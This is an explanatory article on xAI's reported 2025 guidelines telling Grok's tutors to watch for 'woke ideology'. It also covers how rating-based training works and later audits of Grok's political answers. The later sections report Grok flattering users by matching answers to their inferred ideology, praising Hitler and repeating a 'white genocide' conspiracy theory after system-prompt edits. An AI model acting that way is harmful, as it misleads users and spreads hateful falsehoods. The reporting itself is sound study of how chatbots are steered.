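# xAI's training guidelines on "woke ideology" for Grok's tutors

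## How human ratings shape a chatbot, and why xAI wanted to change Grok, 2023–2024

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and is now part of SpaceX. To train it, xAI pays people to write, rate and correct chatbot answers. xAI calls these workers tutors, though most of the industry calls them data annotators. In February 2025 the news site Business Insider reported that xAI had told tutors in internal documents to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" when they judged Grok's answers. "Woke" originally meant alert to racial injustice, but critics now use it for left-wing views on race, gender and identity that they consider dogmatic. "Cancel culture" is a disapproving term for shunning or punishing people over views that others find offensive.

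Musk had promised in December 2023 to make Grok more politically neutral, so the documents raised the question of whether xAI was removing a political lean from its chatbot or adding one. The answer depends on how workers' ratings change what a chatbot writes.

### From web text to rated answers

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pre-training, and it gives the model most of its knowledge but not the habit of answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the half-sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pre-trained supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling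 law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, an assistant that researchers made from the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Post-training turns the first program into the second. It usually begins with example answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) uses the question "What is the capital of France?" as an example. A model that has only been pre-trained is likely to continue with the same question about Germany. After training on thousands of questions paired with good answers, the model replies "Paris", a fact it had already learned.

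Example answers take time to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Developers therefore add a stage of ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early version, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 requests. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably favour. In the last step, the chatbot answered 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure adjusted the chatbot towards answers that scored well. No person rated anything in that step,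 so a limited set of human judgements shaped answers that no rater had seen.

Ratings are now only one part of post-training. Lambert describes a newer method that rewards a model for answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. Programs can't verify answers to most political questions, so training on those questions still depends largely on example answers and people's preferences.

### The arithmetic of a preference

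The usual link between raters' choices and the reward model's numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and equal scores mean an even split. Suppose one answer to a question about immigration, A, sets out the arguments of both camps, and another, B, endorses one camp. If raters prefer A 80 times in 100, the odds are 4 to 1, so A's score must be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's to match them.

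Developers do not let the chatbot chase the highest score without limit, because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble its training examples. They subtract a penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, with a weight, β, that sets how strict the penalty is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to this trade-off. For two answers it comes down to

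new odds of A to B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If the chatbot first gave A and B equally often, a weight of 1 yields odds of 4 to 1, so it gives A 80% of the time. A weight of 0.5 squares the factor of 4 to 16, and A comes up about 94% of the time. The chatbot then gives A more often than its raters chose it, since one in five raters chose B but only one in seventeen answers is B. The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave A beforehand. If it gave A only 10% of the time, the same ratings would raise that to about 31% with a weight of 1 and to 64% with a weight of 0.5.

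These numbers are illustrative. A real model chooses among countless possible answers, and training only approximates the ideal solution. Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. xAI's exact method is not public, and the company may use either approach or something else.

In the model card, or technical summary, for the first Grok model, xAI (2023) wrote that it had tuned the model with feedback from humans and from an earlier model, Grok-0, and listed data from "AI Tutors" alongside internet text. Almost three years later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) mentions example answers and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", but does not describe the rules behind the human signals. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* (December 2025) gave the company zero points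 both for disclosing who produces its new human-made data and for disclosing what instructions those people receive.

### Where a written guideline enters

A rating guideline can change how often raters prefer A to B, which was 80 times in 100 in the example. If raters without instructions split evenly between the two, the reward gap is zero and training doesn't move the chatbot toward either answer. If a sentence in the guideline then leads 80 raters in 100 to choose A, that sentence accounts for the entire gap of 1.39 and for the change that training then makes to the chatbot.

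Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their models followed the preferences of the contractors and, by proxy, those of the researchers, who had drafted the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so instructions had considerable room to influence the ratings. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer, and the team suspected this was because it had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know. Nobody had tested that guess by training the same model twice under different instructions, and the team called for more research on how instructions affect the resulting model.

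Whoever writes the guideline must decide, besides tone, which political questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and, as Timoneda adds, whose views deserve a hearing. OpenAI publishes its version of such rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic as a "constitution". Developers also give the same kind of manual to AI systems, which then grade the chatbot's answers instead of human raters, according to *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, an explainer by Snoswell, an AI accountability researcher at Queensland University of Technology.

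Developers can also steer a chatbot with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and the change lasts until further training alters it. A new system prompt takes effect at once without changing the weights, and deleting it removes the effect. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported complaints from users that Grok had moved to the right, which one expert attributed to a new line in its system prompt telling it to assume that some information from the media is biased. Developers can also install filters that block a request or alter an answer. They disclose only part of all this, and Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. A shift in Grok's politics is therefore not, by itself, evidence about its tutors.

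### Musk's complaint and Grok's first answers

Musk was attacking rival chatbots before Grok existed. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI's programmers were "training the AI to lie" and promised "a maximum truth-seeking AI" of his own, according to Oremus's Washington Post article *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that it wanted its chatbot to avoid favouring any political group. On X, the social network he owns, Musk equated being "woke" with lying and called training an AI that way "deadly". On this view, making a chatbot less woke means making it more truthful and has little to do with political balance.

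The company's own language was milder. xAI's *Announcing Grok*, published on 3 November 2023, promised tools "useful to people of all backgrounds and political views". It also promised that Grok would have a rebellious streak and would answer "spicy questions" that other systems turn down. xAI gave no way to check either promise.

Paying subscribers of X got access on 8 December 2023, and within two weeks Musk was fielding complaints from the right. The psychologist Jordan Peterson found Grok nearly as woke as ChatGPT. Other users posted screenshots in which Grok said that trans women are real women, endorsed diversity programmes, or, when asked why vaccines cause autism, answered that they do not. Oremus reported that the newspaper's own tests produced the same responses. Whether diversity programmes are worthwhile is partly a question of values, on which a chatbot can lean either way, but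 Grok's answer about vaccines was factually correct. Musk blamed the training text, telling Peterson that the internet "is overrun with woke nonsense".

On launch day, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who studies bias in AI, posted Grok's results on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of more than 60 items that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Grok's results were left-wing and libertarian, close to ChatGPT's but somewhat further left. Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation" but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023). He also called some of the test's questions "outright ridiculous" and said many lacked nuance. One of his examples was the question of whether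 what is good for the most successful corporations is always, ultimately, good for everyone.

Musk had a point about the chart. Rozado agreed that it put Grok further left than some other tests he had run. But his overall conclusion, which Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* quoted that month, was that Grok's answers to politically loaded questions "tend to often be left of center". Musk had now committed xAI to neutrality but rejected the only measure of it under discussion, and he did not propose another.

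The complaint about woke AI reached a far wider public in February 2024, when Google paused its chatbot Gemini's generation of images of people. Users had shared historically inaccurate pictures, including some that showed German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian people. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people and admitted that the tuning had gone wrong. The developer's own adjustment caused the problem in Gemini, whereas Musk had blamed the text of the internet for Grok's.

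### At which stage the lean appears

Rozado took up the same question for written answers in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), giving 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. Most tests put most of the chatbots left of centre, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* confirms that Grok was among them. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the average was −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. The Nolan Test classed most of the same chatbots as centrists, which gives some support to Musk's doubts about such tests. But one badly worded questionnaire is unlikely to explain the agreement among the others.

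He then tested five models that had been through pre-training only. They scored near the centre, which could mean that the chatbots' lean came from post-training rather than internet text, but he called this part of the study inconclusive. The scores were also close to what random answers would produce. About 42% of the models' responses were unusable, against 11% for the chatbots, and when Rozado checked by hand how his software had classified a sample of them, he agreed with it just 56% of the time. The models could also have picked up a lean from web text that becomes visible only once a model has learned to answer questions. His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), lends this some support, because three other methods found a very mild left lean in models with only pre-training. Musk's explanation was therefore probably right in part, but it is unclear how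 large a part.

The study showed much more clearly how easily a developer can shift a model's politics. Rozado trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 snippets of text from magazines such as *National Review*, books by right-leaning writers, and right-leaning answers he had GPT-3.5 generate. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, scored on the right. A left-wing version moved the other way, and a third, trained on material meant to reconcile the two camps, scored nearer the middle. All three learned from example texts rather than ratings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a rating guideline can shift a model.

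Rozado also pointed out that a chatbot can score in the middle either by giving moderate answers throughout or by giving strongly left-wing answers to some questions and strongly right-wing answers to others, which cancel out in the average. Musk's phrase "closer to politically neutral" could describe either case.

Rozado warned against taking his results as evidence that companies had deliberately built in a lean. Developers might have copied it by training their models on text written by ChatGPT, though he doubted that this could explain every model. It might also be an unintended result of prevailing cultural norms or of companies' instructions to their annotators.

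## What the training documents told Grok's tutors, as reported in February 2025

Rozado could only guess what part companies' instructions to annotators played, because developers rarely publish them. Some of xAI's instructions became public in February 2025, when Business Insider published *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*. The article drew on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. They asked for anonymity to protect their careers, and the outlet confirmed their identities. An xAI spokesperson did not respond to requests for comment.

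The Business Insider article describes an onboarding document for new tutors, a later project that xAI called "political neutrality", and Project Aurora, in which tutors compared images. It quotes the onboarding document at length, including three of its graded examples in full. Its account of the neutrality project is based on people who knew of the work, and its account of Aurora is based on tutors, some of the images and a training document.

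### The onboarding document

Five workers said tutors had to review the document when they joined, and current employees said xAI was still using it in early 2025. In it, xAI defined wokeness as being "aware of and actively attentive to important societal facts and issues", especially those of racial and social justice. The wording is identical to the first sense in Merriam-Webster's entry for *woke*, which lists the critics' disapproving sense separately. xAI used the approving definition and then added that wokeness had become "a breeding ground for bias".

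That definition is an odd basis for a rating guideline. It counts a careful, accurate answer about segregation as woke, and it doesn't distinguish attention to such issues from bias about them. Under the disapproving sense of the word, tutors would at least have been looking for some kind of excess.

xAI also listed topics that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them. They included what the company called "social phobias", such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism, as well as "activism" on politics and climate. There is a sensible case for such a rule, since somebody who wants a film recommendation probably doesn't want a remark about racism with it. Whether the rule was even-handed depends on the rest of the list. Most of the topics that Business Insider named are ones the American left raises more often, though antisemitism worries people in both camps. The outlet did not report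 whether the list also covered, say, unprompted patriotism or religion.

The document centered on ten principles. Some have little to do with politics. Grok should respect human life ("we're on Team Human"), be witty at suitable moments and not impersonate Musk unless a user asks. Business Insider covered that last rule in a follow-up article, *Don't let Grok impersonate Elon Musk, xAI tells workers* (2025). Other principles concern Grok's manner. It should be insightful and "minimize equivocation", and it should not preach, bullshit or gaslight.

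The list also includes "Be unbiased", but other principles on it commit Grok to particular values: upholding free speech, using personal freedom as a guide, and not accepting popular narratives uncritically. Someone who wants stricter limits on hate speech would not call these principles neutral. But they don't belong to one party, since personal freedom is as good an argument for legal abortion as for gun ownership.

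For legal reasons, tutors also had to flag answers that sexualised children, shared copyrighted material, defamed somebody or gave out sensitive data such as Social Security numbers.

### The graded examples

xAI graded sample answers from Grok to show tutors how to apply the principles. Business Insider reported only two grades, "a shining example of what Grok should be" for good answers and "a violation of our principles" for bad ones.

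One user asked what the US government was doing about the border crisis. Grok listed more agents and surveillance technology, aid to Central American countries to reduce the causes of migration, more capacity for asylum claims, stricter enforcement, and reform of legal immigration. It ended by saying the government was committed to a "comprehensive and humane approach". xAI graded the answer a violation because it implied that the government was doing enough and left out critics, and so did not give different viewpoints "equal value".

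That verdict is fairly easy to defend. A plain list of measures would have answered the question, but the closing line adds an assurance about the government's intentions. Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed 5,140 adults that January, when Joe Biden was president, and 80% said the government was doing a bad job with the large number of migrants at the border. The Washington Examiner's *Government doing a bad job dealing with influx of immigrants* reports that 89% of Republicans and nearly three-quarters of Democrats held this view, so mentioning critics would not have made the answer a Republican one.

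xAI's reasoning was less neutral than its verdict. The company objected to "absolving the government's responsibility for the crisis", a phrase that takes the government's responsibility for granted. A rule that answers must include the government's critics also works against whichever party is in office. xAI was still using the document in early 2025, so a tutor who applied the rule after Donald Trump's inauguration that January would have marked down answers that left out Trump's critics. Business Insider did not report whether tutors did so.

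Another user asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok said yes and defined racism as prejudice or antagonism towards people because of their racial or ethnic group. In a second paragraph beginning with "however", Grok added that racism is often systemic, that power imbalances favour certain groups, and that the consequences for white people may therefore differ from those for marginalised groups. xAI graded this a violation too, saying that the answer asserted a subjective view without evidence or alternative perspectives, and that "however" undermined what should have remained "a hard yes". Business Insider presented the "hard yes" as a rule for any question on the subject, though the analysis it printed concerns only this answer.

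In xAI's defence, the user asked a yes-or-no question, and Grok answered yes but added a short lecture. People dispute how much a comparison between whole groups should affect the answer, and Grok did not attribute the comparison to anyone. But the lecture did not contradict the yes, and Grok claimed only that the consequences "may not be the same".

xAI's two objections also call for opposite repairs. If the answer lacked evidence and other perspectives, Grok should have written a longer one that set out who holds this view of racism and who rejects it. If the answer should have been a hard yes, Grok should have deleted the second paragraph, and the other perspectives would have gone with it. Some scholars and activists define racism as prejudice combined with institutional power, and on their definition the answer to the user's question is no. A hard yes takes a side against them.

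The answer that xAI graded as a shining example was also about race. A user asked how to define a black person and what Grok thought of the "one-drop rule". Grok based its definition on significant African ancestry and typical physical features. It explained that the rule, which arose in the United States in the era of slavery and segregation, counted anyone with a single known African ancestor as black. Grok called the rule antiquated and too simple, and wrote that people had used it to justify discrimination. xAI praised the answer's historical context and factual reasoning.

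In this example, xAI approved an answer in which Grok discussed slavery and discrimination and gave an opinion without an opposing view. That does not fit the idea that xAI simply wanted right-wing answers. xAI could defend its approval by saying that the user had asked for an opinion and that hardly anyone still supports the rule. Still, a conservative who objects to sorting people by race could endorse the answer as readily as a liberal, so it is weak evidence about xAI's politics either way. A stricter grader might have questioned the definition, since many people think being Black depends on identity or on how others treat a person, not on skin and hair.

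Business Insider quoted only fragments of the next example, in which a user asked for Grok's opinion of "Disney's diversity quota". Grok said it had no personal opinions but wrote that the quota "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation". xAI graded this a violation and an instance of "manipulative tactics" because Grok had discussed characters and storytelling but not Disney's workforce, and because it had denied having opinions and then stated one. Both complaints are reasonable and would apply equally if Grok had attacked the quota. But "manipulative" is a strong word for saying that the quota "could" be beneficial. The user had also assumed that Disney has a diversity quota, and xAI repeated the assumption in its analysis.

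The last example was a type of trick question, asking whether misgendering people (referring to them as a gender they don't identify with) or a nuclear war would harm humanity more. The investor Marc Andreessen said in early February 2025 that he tested chatbots with similar questions, and that the chatbot always wanted "to set off a nuke". xAI's preferred answer was that misgendering can be "hurtful and disrespectful" but that the scale of harm would be "significantly different". The concession that misgendering can hurt is more surprising than the ranking, because xAI could have asked for just the answer "nuclear war". By the standard of the racism example, the concession is an unrequested qualification.

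### Looking for a common rule

Neither a rule against taking sides nor a rule that Grok should always include an opposing view explains all five verdicts.

| Question | Position in the answer | Opposing view included? | xAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border crisis | The government is acting and means well | No | Violation |
| Racism against white people | It exists, but its consequences may differ | No | Violation |
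| One-drop rule | It is outdated and has done harm | No | Shining example |
| Disney's diversity quota | It could be beneficial | Not reported | Violation |
| Misgendering or nuclear war | Misgendering hurts, but the scale of harm differs greatly | Not reported | Preferred answer |

A more charitable rule, which fits the examples better, is that Grok may take a position nearly everyone shares and should otherwise present several views or keep quiet. Under that rule, Grok may condemn the one-drop rule but may not vouch for the government's border policy. The racism example fits if the dictionary definition of racism is settled. If that definition is disputed, xAI should have asked for both definitions.

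xAI may simply have been marking down left-wing answers. That uncharitable rule fits the examples about as well, since all three violations leaned towards a Democratic administration or progressive views. But Business Insider chose which examples to publish, and a chatbot that starts out left of centre, as Rozado's tests suggested Grok did, will mostly make left-leaning mistakes. Readers could tell the two rules apart only by seeing how xAI graded a right-leaning answer, such as one that vouched for a Republican government, and the published examples don't include one.

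Two of the document's general instructions could conflict. xAI wrote that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and that it should avoid responses claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". The two are compatible if the first covers questions of value and the second covers questions of fact. Grok would then give no opinion on whether to adopt a carbon tax, but would answer plainly when asked whether the climate is warming.

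A plain fact often contradicts somebody's bias. For example, a user asked Grok in 2023 why vaccines cause autism. Flatly denying that they do would contradict the user's belief, while a balanced answer would give merit to a claim that has none. The second instruction surely has to take priority here, but someone must decide which claims have no merit, and Business Insider quoted no procedure for doing so. The usual procedure would be to appeal to expert consensus, which the principle about popular narratives could lead a tutor to distrust.

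Tutors would therefore have had to rely on the graded examples or their own views. Because xAI called "however" the "key indicator" of the fault in the racism answer, tutors might have been tempted to mark down any answer that used the word. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn to penalize the word itself, even where it introduces a needed correction. This is speculation, but reward models do learn from whatever distinguishes the answers raters prefer.

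### The "political neutrality" project

In late 2024, xAI started a project that it described as "political neutrality", according to two people with knowledge of it. Tutors had to write questions that would challenge Grok on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, and then refine its responses. They also had to train it to watch for creeping political correctness, such as using terms like LGBTQ+ when the user had not brought them up.

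All three reported subjects are associated with the left, so if Grok leaned left, they were sensible places to work on because the lean was likely to show there. But such a correction needs some measurement of when the chatbot has reached the middle, and Business Insider reported none. Musk didn't give one in his public remarks either. On 17 February 2025 he promised that the newest Grok would be more "based", slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects, and would put truth above "political correctness". That month Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had a different target in mind, a slight bias towards Trump because he had won the popular vote.

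The project had another aim that had less to do with left and right. Tutors were to make Grok more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories, and less cautious about giving offence. Some dismissed ideas turn out to be true, so a chatbot that rejects them too quickly will sometimes be wrong. But the aim is hard to reconcile with the onboarding document's instruction against false balance. For example, a tutor who rewards Grok for keeping an open mind about whether the moon landing was staged is rewarding false balance, because that claim has no merit.

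Business Insider mentioned in the same passage that in February 2025 xAI had given Grok's voice mode a "conspiracy" personality that encouraged users to chat about staged moon landings and politicians who control the weather. It did not report that the personality resulted from the neutrality project.

### Project Aurora

xAI launched Project Aurora in November 2024, the month of the US presidential election, to improve Grok's visual skills. Six tutors said that they had reviewed hundreds of AI-generated images involving Trump, Musk and Kamala Harris, the vice president and Trump's opponent. For each prompt they looked at eight images and picked at least two that matched it best. In some of those that Business Insider saw, Trump was Superman striking Harris down, or a Roman soldier towering over her while she raised her hands. Another showed him as a Black man. The workers understood that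 the images came from what users of X had asked for.

That would explain a good deal. Many users wanted pictures of the candidates that month, and a tutor can judge which image best matches a request for Trump as Superman without approving of the request. It explains the ten images that xAI gave tutors as examples less well, because somebody at the company chose them. Four were openly political. They showed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had endorsed Trump; cats with Trump 2024 signs; the words "Trump landslide" on a red mountain; and the liberal donor George Soros in hell. None of the four favoured the Democrats. Even so, the tutors were grading how well pictures matched prompts, so the project is evidence about the material xAI showed them and only indirect evidence about Grok's written answers.

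### How workers and researchers saw the instructions

Four workers told Business Insider that xAI's methods appeared to heavily prioritise right-wing beliefs. One worker described the general idea as "training the MAGA version of ChatGPT", after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". The same worker thought that xAI had designed the training process for tutors to filter out people with left-leaning views, but Business Insider did not report how. If the worker was right, the filter could matter as much as the document, because tutors use their own judgement where a guideline gives no instruction.

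A worker who had done similar jobs elsewhere found the focus on politics unremarkable. The worker said people thought the job was unique because of Musk, but "really it's just very normal work". The two accounts can both be true. Any developer has to decide how its chatbot should handle political questions, so rating such answers may be routine, and xAI's instructions may still have leaned right. Seven people are also a small sample of a tutor team that Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* put at about 1,500 workers and contractors later that year, and employees who talk to a reporter may be unhappier than those who don't.

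Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher who has studied data annotation, saw the training method as a reaction to companies such as Google, whose Gemini images had caused an outcry a year earlier. He said it was "a way for Grok to differentiate itself" and that there seemed to be an audience for it. His explanation gives xAI a commercial motive but does not establish whether the company wanted Grok to be politically centrist or right of centre, since either could distinguish it from left-leaning rivals.

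Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, said xAI "does seem like the biggest company in the space" that was actively trying to take a political stance. He thought other developers had an incentive to keep their chatbots acceptable to advertisers, and he would be surprised if they explicitly told annotators to let a chatbot entertain conspiracy theories or risk offending users. But he also said that little is known about how OpenAI or Meta train their chatbots on polarising issues. His comparison is therefore between xAI's leaked instructions and its rivals' public behaviour, and the rivals' own instructions might also be surprising.

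### From the document to the ratings

A rating guideline affects a chatbot only through the ratings people give under it. Business Insider did not report how many answers tutors graded using the document, how many of those were about politics, or whether supervisors checked that tutors followed it. It also did not report how much weight xAI gave these ratings in training relative to example answers and feedback from other models. Tutors who disliked the document may have ignored it. Much of their work also had nothing to do with politics. Generalist tutors annotated videos and did writing assignments, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

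Those layoffs, in September 2025, removed many of the people xAI had written the document for. The company told staff by email that it no longer needed most generalist tutors, and it announced plans to expand its team of specialists tenfold. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the team included hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science. It is not publicly known whether they work from the same principles, a revised set or none.

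## How Grok's political answers changed, 2025–2026

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, a few months after the "political neutrality" project began. If the tutors' ratings had moved Grok's politics, this was the first major release in which outsiders might have noticed. Many users noticed the opposite and joked that Musk had failed to make his chatbot less woke. Grok told some of them that Musk "spreads lies", and others posted screenshots in which it said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. xAI quickly patched the answer about the death penalty. But these answers concern two men, and a chatbot can call Musk a liar without leaning left on taxes or abortion.

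If Grok 3 did lean left, the training text may have shifted it left by more than xAI's later training shifted it back. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that Grok's answers likely lean left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from text they had written. Or perhaps xAI had hardly tried to move Grok to the right. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to argue like a Republican by asking it to, and Rozado had already built RightWingGPT, so xAI could surely have made a right-wing Grok if it was determined to. The documents Business Insider obtained show that xAI was making some effort by late 2024, but not how much.

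Rozado then gave the newest models four political orientation tests. As a group they still leaned left of centre, but Grok 3 was closer to the centre, most clearly when he averaged each model's four results. In 2023 he had placed Grok slightly further left than ChatGPT. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* mentions that Musk was by now sharing research that put Grok nearer the centre than its rivals. The timing fits the neutrality project, but Grok 3 was a new model rather than an old one with extra ratings, so different training text or example answers could have had the same effect.

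### A faster way to steer

That same month, users discovered an instruction in Grok's public system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once people pointed it out.

In May 2025 another employee, acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, the conspiracy theory that someone is organising the extermination of the country's white minority. Grok repeated it in public until xAI disabled the instruction, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 6 July the prompt instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. Grok soon praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI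 apologised and withdrew the line. On 11 July a new prompt instructed Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on 15 July xAI brought back a version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

Grok's answers about the number of genders changed from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to only two by 11 July, with the earlier idea described as "subjective fluff". To get this result from its tutors, xAI would have had to collect new ratings and retrain the model within three days, so a new prompt is a much more likely cause.

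The New York Times measured the effect of such edits in September 2025. It put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API, which lets programmers query a model directly, using system prompts from different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent in America since 2016. Under xAI's 16 May prompt, Grok responded that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". Under a July prompt, it responded that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

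By 11 July, more than half of the answers to the 41 questions had moved to the right, mainly those on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times excerpt on FlowingData. The prompts therefore pushed Grok to the right overall, but imprecisely, and on social issues they may have worked against what Musk wanted.

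The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. According to The Decoder, its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts, not the tutors, caused the public chatbot's lean that summer. If both products used the same model, any effect of the tutors' ratings would have appeared in the business version too. But "neutral" is relative here, because Rozado's tests put ChatGPT and Gemini left of centre.

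### Quizzes and short answers

For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published in late 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz that places Americans on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked every question three times in new chats and, if a chatbot refused, told it up to five times to pick one of the listed answers. Grok's results on the two tests seem to conflict. Compared with Rozado's earlier results, it had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, while the other mainstream chatbots had barely moved. But on Pew's quiz it came out as an "establishment liberal", on the left of the scale.

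These results are compatible, since a chatbot can move right and still be on the left. The quizzes also cover different things. The Political Compass has 62 statements on topics from globalisation to abortion, while some of Pew's questions concern people's feelings toward the two American parties.

The Brookings researchers thought that fine-tuning, or further training of the model, most likely caused Grok's shift. In their own example, though, the answer changed overnight, which is very little time for a round of training but enough for a new prompt. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day Grok's answer was low birth rates.

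In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), The Washington Post put more than two dozen questions to six models through their APIs, asking for written answers of up to 30 words instead of quiz responses. The questions came from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. A reporter noted whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

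The Decoder reports that Grok argued only the left's case in 40% of its answers, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were so few questions that one answer changes a model's share by three or four percentage points, so the gap between Grok and Claude is negligible. Claude presented both sides in its other answers (57%), whereas Grok sometimes argued only for the right, for instance on trans rights. An average score would partly hide Grok's mix of left-only and right-only answers, as Rozado had warned.

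Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room to add context. A 30-word limit probably makes one-sided answers more common, but it doesn't force them, since Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok's answer on trans rights matches Musk's public position, which The Decoder took as a sign that someone at xAI had intervened on certain topics. That is plausible, but a single topic is weak evidence, and any intervention could have been a line of instructions, a set of example answers or the tutors' ratings.

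### What Grok tells different users

These tests gave Grok no information about the person asking. Timoneda instead scripted users who, over seven messages, mentioned an opinion on abortion in passing, then asked whether it should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran the script with Grok 3 in February 2026 and with Grok 4.3 in July. Each of five user identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, had 50 conversations with each model. AI judges scored the answers that took a position from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

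| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers) | 0.83 |
| All users, with refusals scored as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Both models usually refused to take a side, so the averages in the last row barely differ. When Grok 3 did answer, it told users on both sides roughly what they wanted to hear. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives, but it gave strong liberals answers near the middle or slightly against their views. It also answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 did.

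Timoneda concludes that the newer model leans more conservative. The table supports this for liberal users, but moderate conservatives got a less restrictive answer from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3. Grok 4.3 refused in 85% of its answers on abortion, and the main estimate of how far it followed the user rests on only 122 answers. A single AI judge scored the comparison between the two releases, and Timoneda did not preregister the plan for the earlier set of conversations.

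After the questions on abortion, the user asked about access to guns, which had not come up before. Grok 4.3 was the only one of the six systems whose answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion. This result is harder to attribute to chance. Grok had apparently inferred the user's general ideology and adapted to it.

Ordinary users may reveal much less about themselves. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes a Princeton audit conducted just before the midterm elections. In it, 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT is a different product from Grok, but the result suggests that Timoneda's scripts bring out more accommodation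 than everyday use does.

How testers define neutrality can affect the results more than what the model knows. In a test by the company Vetto, a simulated user held conversations of 26 to 30 messages with each model across 54 scenarios, and a panel of four AI models judged the answers against 11 criteria for neutrality. Grok 4.3 came first with a pass rate of 72%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 57%, GPT-5.5 with 34% and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 30%. Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last. Vetto tested whether a model gives way to a user over many messages, whereas the Post checked whether one short answer mentioned both sides, so a model can easily pass one test and fail the other.

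### When Grok has to pick a candidate

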